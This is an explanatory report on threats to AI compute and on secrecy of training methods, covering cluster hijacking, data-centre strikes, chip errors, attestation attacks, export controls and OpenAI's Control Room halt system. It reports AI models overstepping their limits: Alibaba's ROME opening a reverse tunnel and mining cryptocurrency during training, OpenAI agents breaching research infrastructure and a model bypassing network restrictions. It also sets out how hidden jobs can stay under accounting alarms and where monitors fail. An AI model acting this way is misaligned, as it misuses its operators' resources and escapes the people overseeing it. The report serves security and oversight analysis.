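When an intruder uses a company's cluster without permission, the loss stops once the company removes the intruder. Physical destruction is much harder to reverse. A company can restore a deleted repository from a backup, but to replace a burnt-out data centre it has to buy and install new chips, power equipment and cooling.

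| Loss | Example | What the owner loses | How the owner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else uses it | An intruder mines cryptocurrency on a training cluster | Chip-hours, and perhaps files on the same machines | Odd jobs, network traffic or bills |
| The owner can't use it | A drone hits the power supply | Time, and any data stored only there | Immediately |
| It computes wrongly | A faulty chip returns a wrong product | Confidence in the models trained on it | Possibly never |

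### Who can run a job

A scheduler is the program that shares out a cluster's chips. A researcher submits a job by specifying a program, the number of chips it needs and the project whose quota it will use. The scheduler checks the researcher's login, checks that the request is within the quota, and starts the job when enough chips are free. In a rented cloud, anyone who holds an access key with the right permissions can start machines, and the provider bills the account's owner. Security therefore depends on logins and keys, and on whether the scheduler requires them.

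Ray, a free program that spreads AI jobs across many machines, accepted jobs without a login because its developers meant it only for closed networks. Many users connected it to the internet anyway. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, a first wave of attacks on these users' clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second wave by a different group.

The attackers sent Ray servers across the internet a small test job that told each machine to contact a server they were watching. Any machine that did so was open to attack. Their next program counted the cluster's processors and requested 60 per cent of them for mining cryptocurrency, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. They used Ray's scheduler to put a copy on every machine and disguised the miner as a system process. On one cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, Ray's dashboard showed no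 use of the graphics processors while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory was occupied.

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, so 60 per cent of it was worth about $5,000 a day. The intruders could also read what was on the machines, and one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

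Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Their company, Oligo, sells protection against such attacks. A frontier developer is unlikely to leave its main scheduler open in this way, but a small team's forgotten test cluster is a more plausible weak point.

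Intruders with stolen cloud keys can use a victim's computing power without exploiting a mistake in the scheduler. In December 2025 Amazon described a campaign in which attackers with stolen keys were mining cryptocurrency within ten minutes of getting in. They also turned on a setting that stops machines from being deleted, which slowed the owners' response. Other thieves use stolen keys to run commercial language models at the victim's expense, which the security firm Sysdig estimated in 2024 could exceed $46,000 a day.

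### Agents that used processors for their own purposes

An AI model can also use computing power without authorisation. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of Alibaba's ROME model, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, and their times matched episodes of reinforcement learning in which the model was using tools and running code.

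According to the logs, the model started these actions itself. In one case it opened a reverse tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside machine send commands in. This avoids firewall rules that block incoming connections. The model also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. None of the task prompts included instructions to do either.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the model's actions caused the traffic, but they don't show why it acted that way. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of optimising an agent that can use tools, but instructions hidden in a training file could produce similar logs. The account also omits how many chips were used and how long the mining lasted, so the loss may have been small. The researchers responded by writing new training examples in which the model is tempted to breach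 security but acts safely.

A quota would not have prevented the mining, because the scheduler had already assigned those chips to the training job. The firewall detected it because mining needs an external connection. A model that used the chips only within the cluster would not have triggered the same alarm.

A more serious incident followed at OpenAI in July 2026. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that AI agents in internal cybersecurity tests exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised communication channels and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some kinds of frontier model runs in its research clusters, and said that raising its security standards had caused great cost and delays to research.

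### How large a hidden job could be

Job accounting compares the compute a team uses with what it normally uses or is allowed to use. Normal use varies from day to day, so a small hidden job can go unnoticed.

Suppose a team uses 1,000 chips on an average day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the company investigates any day above 1,150. That threshold is three standard deviations above the average, so honest work would trigger an investigation about once every two years. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, or about $84 a day at the midpoint.

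| Hidden chips | Chance of an alarm each day | Average time to an alarm | Value taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6% | 161 days | $338,000 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 44 days | $185,000 |
| 100 | 16% | 6 days | $53,000 |
| 150 | 50% | 2 days | $25,000 |

A thief who uses a few chips for a long time can take more computing power in total than one who uses many and is caught sooner. Twenty-five chips could train a useful small model. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiment, trained on 260 billion tokens, needed about 2 × 10²² calculations. Twenty-five A100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish in 75 days, less than half the average time to an alarm. A frontier model would need far more computing power than they could supply.

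The company can do better by also checking monthly averages. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so the standard deviation of a 30-day average is 50 ÷ √30, or about 9 chips. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or about 27 chips, would almost certainly catch a 50-chip job in its first month and would have a 40 per cent chance of catching a 25-chip job.

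These calculations treat days as independent and assume that the team's normal use stays constant. The second assumption is unrealistic at present. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but by mid-August was spending over $600 a day, at customer prices, on running models. The heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day. An alarm at $7,000 would flag a tenth of the research staff every day and still let the median researcher hide $6,400 of extra use.

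The company also cannot detect a hidden job from total use if that job takes chips from a legitimate one. It has to compare output with chip-hours. If a training job processes 10 per cent fewer tokens an hour than an identical job did last week, the cause could be a fault, a bad setting or a cryptocurrency miner.

### Stopping a job

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI research model bypassed the internet restrictions in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as staff expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

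OpenAI responded in November with a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it ends a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the procedure:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe.
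2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its requests.

The delay occurs because engines store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking them again for every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. It put the control in the inference engine rather than in researchers' job code because researchers constantly rewrite that code, which makes it a poor place for a safety mechanism.

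The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. Most of the September delay came before that point, so faster shutdown helps only if the decision is also fast. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model monitoring each frontier training run can now send the stop order itself, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

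CIOL notes that a stopped job's own process may keep running, although it gets no further output from the model. In a case like ROME's, cutting off the model would leave the mining program running until someone ended the process or blocked its network traffic, because a miner doesn't need a language model once it has started. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how often it has stopped jobs by mistake.

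If Control Room fails, engines refuse all requests. This is safer against a runaway model, but it means a saboteur could halt research across the company by attacking a single service. Monitoring also uses compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the figure at 20% in its headline.

### Power, cooling and drones

A large training run is easy to interrupt because its chips work in step. If one network link fails, thousands of chips wait. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, nearly eight a day, mostly from hardware faults. Developers save the model's state at intervals so they can resume from the last copy.

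Control software can also take working chips out of service. In July 2025, a faulty code change reached a cluster that managed OpenAI's low-priority jobs. The cluster also managed some of the models serving customers, so errors in ChatGPT's search rose for about 35 minutes (OpenAI, 2025).

Data centres have standby generators and spare cooling for ordinary failures, but in 2026 several came under military attack. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Fire suppression systems caused further water damage. AWS divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware).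 Banks, payment firms and a delivery company reported disruption.

Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, although most customers had recovered elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. A developer that kept its only copy of a dataset or a half-trained model in such a zone would have lost it permanently.

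Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in the autumn. A Russian strike in Kyiv on 23 September disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, one that Sberbank was building, and one used by the social media company VK.

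Two of the Yandex sites shut down completely. Antoniuk (2026) wrote in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that one of these, at Sasovo, reportedly housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites, but experts quoted in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026) thought that rebuilding could take months or years. The supercomputers ran on A100 chips, which American export controls make hard for Russia to replace.

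A frontier developer can serve customers from any site that has chips and a copy of the weights, but a training run needs a very large number of closely connected chips in one place, and there may be no spare cluster of that size. If the cluster were lost, saved copies of the model would preserve the work already done, but the developer might have nowhere to continue it.

None of the struck sites is known to have been training a frontier model, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race. It argues that any large data centre has the same weaknesses, because it is big, can't move and has interdependent systems. Mint's *Decoded* (2026) adds that damage to power or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact.

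Spare capacity abroad has the best record of any defence so far. MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but it had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so only about one customer in 20 was affected. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes shields around generators and ventilation units, overhead netting, and radar and cameras to detect drones. Aviation law generally forbids operators from jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission, so they can do little about the drones they detect.

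Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage will rise steeply once AI does much of the research, because even a short delay could then decide who leads. A hidden slowdown of 5 per cent would stretch a 90-day training run to almost 95 days. A covert attacker would prefer sabotage that looks like a fault. At Meta's failure rate of about eight interruptions a day, a saboteur who caused one more each day would add less than the normal daily variation, which is nearly three in either direction.

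### Chips that give wrong answers

A chip that keeps working but occasionally returns a wrong number may do more harm than one that stops, because it can spoil a model without anyone noticing. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta traced six of the 419 interruptions in its run to such errors. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, Google said it expected them to affect training every week or two.

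Large errors show up in the loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch throughout a run. The loss may jump, or the program may produce a result that isn't a number. Small errors are harder to see. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines with ones known to be faulty. They found that most errors were small, but models trained on faulty machines could drift towards different weights even when the loss looked almost normal.

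Comparing copies of the model catches only some of these errors. In a typical training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy and process different examples. They average their proposed changes to the weights and apply the result. An error that corrupts one copy after the averaging makes it differ from the others, but an earlier error spreads to every copy through the averaging, so the copies still match. The developer can find these earlier errors by repeating the step on another machine and comparing the results.

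Some calculations have a cheaper check. Suppose a chip multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, and returns C. The developer picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the check about 100 million, or 0.07 per cent as many. But chips round their results, so the developer has to tolerate small differences, and an error below that tolerance passes the check.

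These methods work best against accidents, which affect individual chips. Altered firmware could make every chip of one type produce the same error, so repeating a step on a second chip would give the same wrong answer. The developer would need to repeat it on a different type of chip, where normal rounding differences make the comparison less exact. There is no public record of anyone sabotaging a frontier training run like this. It would also take far more skill than mining cryptocurrency, since the fault has to do damage while keeping the loss curve plausible.

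Secure boot makes firmware harder to alter, because the chip runs only code that its manufacturer has signed. It doesn't protect against a flaw in the signed code or a thief who has the manufacturer's signing key, so Nevo's complaint that firmware on AI processors usually goes unaudited still matters.

Counterfeit parts are usually sold to defraud buyers rather than to spy on them. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which reached military systems. Such parts fail more often than genuine ones, and a buyer whose checks miss them would also miss a deliberately altered device. Buyers can reduce the risk by buying directly from the manufacturer and checking each part's cryptographic identity.

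### Confidential computing and attestation

A developer that rents chips has to trust the landlord's staff and software. Confidential computing reduces that trust by running a program in a protected area of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. Attestation lets a distant customer check that the protection is on:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and certifies the matching public key.
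2. When the protected area starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software loaded into it.
3. The processor encrypts whatever the protected area writes to memory.
4. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number and the hash, which proves that the report is new.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
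6. If both are right, the customer sends the key that unlocks its weights, code or data.

Recent Nvidia processors can produce their own reports and exchange encrypted data with a protected area on the main processor. These features could also record which program ran on which chips, and builds made in protected hardware already depend on them.

This protection depends on the key staying secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's protected areas. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys. With a stolen attestation key, they could sign false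 reports, which they also used to undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI processors. Battering RAM, a separate attack published that autumn, used a $50 device on an older type of memory.

Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say they never designed their products to resist that. Confidential computing still helps protect against a remote intruder or a curious administrator with no access to the hardware. It offers much less protection against a dishonest data centre owner, or a government that can enter the building. The customer can't detect these attacks from the attestation report, because a false report carries a valid signature. A developer that relies on attestation therefore also needs locked racks, guards and a way to tell whether anyone has opened a server.

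### Chips, borders and remote rental

Governments also try to keep compute from some countries, which limits what rivals there can do with stolen training methods. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions through false paperwork and companies in third countries. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed. Figures from prosecutions are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of which the smugglers had relabelled under an invented brand.

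Instead of moving chips across a border, companies can rent them remotely in a country where they are legal. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. That suggests remote rental matters a great deal, though the estimate may also reflect what Moonshot wants American officials to hear.

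The rule depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are. Anthropic says resellers have hidden the users of thousands of Claude accounts, and a shell company could similarly hide who is using rented chips. Operators would more easily spot a customer renting 10,000 chips for three months than one renting 50.

Location verification is meant to detect smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip had not been moved to China. A smuggler can't cheat by slowing the reply, because delays only make the chip look further away. But a smuggler who extracted the signing key could answer from a computer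 in Malaysia while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from main processors rather than AI chips, but a smuggler would have physical access to the chip for as long as an attack took.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for location verification on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Nvidia opposes compulsory controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in a way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile states a single weakness to exploit across the world's computers. Nvidia also has sales to protect in China, where regulators had summoned it a few days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip made for that market.

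TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, by contrast called in 2025 for stop switches in AI clusters, because safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware will follow its instructions. This only partly conflicts with Reber's position, since Ho was talking about control over machines that run dangerous models, whereas Reber mainly worried about control by someone other than the owner. A switch that only the owner can use would still be a target for sabotage, but it would not give a foreign government power over customers.

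Reber's objection is also weaker against location checks than against remote shutdown, because a request that only times a chip's reply can't turn the chip off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies.

Privacy advocates worry that a system that regularly reports a chip's location could later report who is using it and for what, and that a government could demand those records. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar case in the 1990s against the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to decrypt calls, and the government abandoned it. A location check can be much narrower, because the server needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, and a law could forbid collecting anything more. Such a check would catch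 some smuggled chips, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

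## Whether algorithmic insights should be kept secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no side on which insights a company should protect. They call the choice between spreading broadly useful insights and controlling them "highly contested", and think the right choice may change as AI gains new abilities.

The case for secrecy has four premises:

1. Some insights greatly speed up AI development.
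2. Rivals or criminals would use them.
3. Secrecy delays those people long enough to matter.
4. The delay is worth its cost.

### Aschenbrenner's case and later versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for secrecy in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that methods needed strong protection years before weights did, because companies were already inventing the techniques AGI would depend on. He expected American companies to stay years ahead of China if they kept those techniques to themselves, and thought this lead could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. He also pointed out that export controls perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while American companies were leaking methods worth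 about as much.

Aschenbrenner also thought a long lead would make AI safer. A country one or two years ahead could, for example, take an extra six months to research how to control a superintelligent system. With a lead of only a month or two, it would be under pressure to skip that research.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the wartime race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite was useless. The Germans had no published figure to check against, so they pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. But Fermi's secret was that valuable only because Bothe had made a mistake,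 and wartime secrecy failed to keep out Soviet spies.

Later national security arguments focus on unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, warns that China could use a stolen internal model to speed up its own research or distil it into cheaper ones. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, make a similar case, but want the government to require companies to disclose more about those models as well as secure them better. A more specific concern emerged in December 2026, when News' *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary*, citing Axios, reported that US intelligence officials fear China could steal AI technology that would help it break encryption.

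### How much methods matter

The best evidence against the first premise comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and separates the effect of compute from the effects of methods shared across the field and of each company's own techniques. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

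That comparison spans more than two years of rapid growth in compute. Compute can't explain much of the difference between two rivals with similar numbers of chips at the same time, so stolen methods could still matter a great deal. The study's figures give a rough idea of how much. Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. A hundredfold increase would lift it to 83 per cent. If Aschenbrenner's valuation is right, stolen methods would bring a large gain on this test.

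Mertens and colleagues also found that companies' own techniques matter most below the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. But this gap also reflects better datasets and training on other models' answers, so not all of it comes from secret methods.

### Who would use a leaked method

Few people dispute that a large rival would use a better training method if it had one. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance had tried to recruit almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. It is less certain that criminals would use such a method, since they seldom have enough chips to train a large model.

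Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods that apply after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out long tasks). These methods are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to make a public model more capable. A developer can't withdraw the model's weights once people have downloaded them, so keeping such a method secret may be one of the few controls left.

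But the same method could help a university or a hospital. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast techniques that improve medical reasoning with ones that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. The case for secrecy is strongest for a narrow technique with mainly dangerous uses, and much weaker for a general way of making small models cheaper, since most of its users would be harmless.

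### How long a secret lasts

Many critics of secrecy think rivals will soon find the same methods anyway. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said in a talk released in November 2026 that confidentiality will become a less effective defence. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* explains that a company with sufficiently capable AI could work out a hidden technique without stealing anything. But if the leader has much better AI researchers, automation could widen its lead instead.

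Published research also gives rivals a head start on some secrets. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses "recurrent depth", a way of passing information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. This lets the model do some of its reasoning in numbers instead of written words. Olson notes in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that academics had studied this kind of reasoning for years. The basic idea is therefore public, though OpenAI's settings may be secret.

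Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that some UK staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have contracts that stop them from joining a rival for up to a year while the company keeps paying them. Two former employees said six months was common. A researcher's knowledge is still useful to a rival after six months, but it is less current.

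Aschenbrenner replied that other industries keep ideas secret even when they are just as easy to pass on. People had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a quantitative trading firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their advantage. He thought only dozens of people at an AI company needed the key details of a breakthrough, although thousands had access to the most important secrets at the time.

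The gap between American and Chinese models is much shorter than the years Aschenbrenner hoped for. In 2025 The Cipher Brief cited estimates of 7 to 10 months. In April 2026 DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Leaks, distillation and independent discovery could each have produced the short gap, so it doesn't confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years. At least one important method reached everyone through publication. He expected reinforcement learning to be among the next big advances, and DeepSeek published an account of how it used the technique to train R1.

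Some evidence also suggests that secrets last. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between companies over two and a half years. Those differences should have been small if every useful technique spread within months.

### How publication has changed

OpenAI's founders discussed secrecy almost from the beginning. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe AI. But he thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruit researchers.

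Google DeepMind later became more restrictive about publishing its research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who couldn't imagine the company now releasing the paper that introduced the transformer. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, objected that such restrictions would stifle innovation.

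The trend seems to extend across the industry. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that developers now disclose the least about their most capable models and little about how they train them, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

A study by John Ioannidis, who researches scientific practice at Stanford, is less useful for measuring change. He and his team searched for papers from 317 private AI companies, each worth over $1 billion, and found that more than half had never produced one with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. But the count leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies now publish their research, and most of the 317 companies don't build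 frontier models.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, attributes the lack of papers to commercial incentives. AI companies often gain little from disclosing their research, whereas drug companies can patent what they publish. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta says nobody paid the company for it. AI companies would therefore probably continue to keep research secret even if nobody worried about foreign spies.

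### What outside safety researchers can't see

Opponents of secrecy argue that it hides the information people need to find faults. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski writes that safety is "error correction", and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because many talented people could study their failures. He therefore wants more researchers to have access to frontier AI, precisely because it might be so dangerous.

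Companies can use the same restrictions to hide embarrassing results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, calls keeping important safety research proprietary "safety hoarding", but acknowledges that its account of companies' motives is partly speculative.

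Recurrent depth shows why a model's design can matter to outsiders. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. Recurrent depth lets a model do some of its reasoning in numbers instead, which takes less computing power but is much harder to read. OpenAI said it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model, though it reportedly limited the use of recurrent depth so that staff could still follow the reasoning. Outsiders who don't know the design can't easily check whether that limit is adequate.

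Secrecy also affects who is left to scrutinise AI companies. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for these companies, partly for money and partly because they can't see important decisions from outside. They learn more there but lose some of their independence.

### A few companies with the knowledge

Konwinski also warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can do leading research only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the open-model platform Hugging Face, similarly told CBS in December 2026 that it was "kind of like insane" that two companies could create such a national security risk.

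Publishing methods would help only partly. If compute explains most frontier performance, a university with every training method still couldn't build a leading model. Publication would help people working on smaller models more, because companies' own techniques make a bigger difference there. It would also let academics study dangerous designs at small scale.

Aschenbrenner doesn't deny that secrecy concentrates knowledge. He thinks companies can't protect themselves from a determined state without government help, so his plan would also give a government more power over AI. Someone who distrusts that government as much as a foreign one has little reason to support the plan.

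### The cost to the company's own research

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow research by 10 per cent. He thought the trade-off was bad for a single company competing with others but good for the country, because progress at 90 per cent of full speed is better than losing every secret. Delaney and Acharya likewise warn that strict security could slow development and put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture, so the market won't provide enough security.

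The comparison is too favourable to secrecy, because it assumes that weak security leaks everything at once and strong security leaks nothing. Over two years, a leader slowed by 10 per cent loses 2.4 months of progress, so secrecy lengthens the lead only if it sets the rival back by more than that. If the rival would have been four months behind without secrecy, and secrecy sets it back another four months, the lead grows by 1.6 months. If secrecy sets the rival back only two months, the lead shrinks by 0.4 months. Someone who wants all AI development to slow down might not see the lost progress as a drawback.

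### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The investigation began after a news article about Astra's design, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

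The three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account. They say they raised concerns internally about designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand, and that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which they denied being the source of the article and said they had acted within the company's working norms. They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

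OpenAI said its decisions to fire three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

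In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who supports keeping algorithmic insights secret, over an alleged leak. He said it was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence concerns information that OpenAI won't release. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks a valuable design. But if only the company can see the evidence, it could use the same accusation against a critic, and employees have to guess which conversations are safe. An independent body with access to the evidence could settle such disputes without publishing the design.

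### Sharing with some people but not everyone

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped developers make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also made the models far more useful. Keeping the method secret would have denied both benefits to other companies. Research into how models work internally presents a similar problem, since someone who understands a model better may also find ways to improve it. One proposal is to share such findings within a network of people who promise not to use them to build more capable models. That promise would be hard to enforce, and the network would exclude researchers whom no member knows.

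A company can sometimes publish a method's effect on safety without explaining how to reproduce the method. OpenAI did this to some extent when it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. It could also publish how much of Astra's reasoning is hidden, which would help outsiders more than it would help rivals copy the method.

Outside evaluators can check claims like these if they see more than the public does. Anthropic has given METR staff access similar to an employee's, but excludes model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings after a separate assessment. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies feared evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at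 once.

Banning evaluators from working for two companies at once seems reasonable, although it would make the companies' safety harder to compare. Letting a company control what evaluators publish is harder to defend, because the company could remove a finding that is damaging rather than secret. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes only confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. A second evaluator who saw the full version could check whether the cuts were justified.

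Governments are another possible audience. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. The companies had told the US government but did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

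Delangue responded that defenders needed more openness to adapt. But defenders can adopt the new standards without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the method would probably help attackers more. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early and warn people, but researchers can do both without publishing an attack. Even without the method, other countries now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

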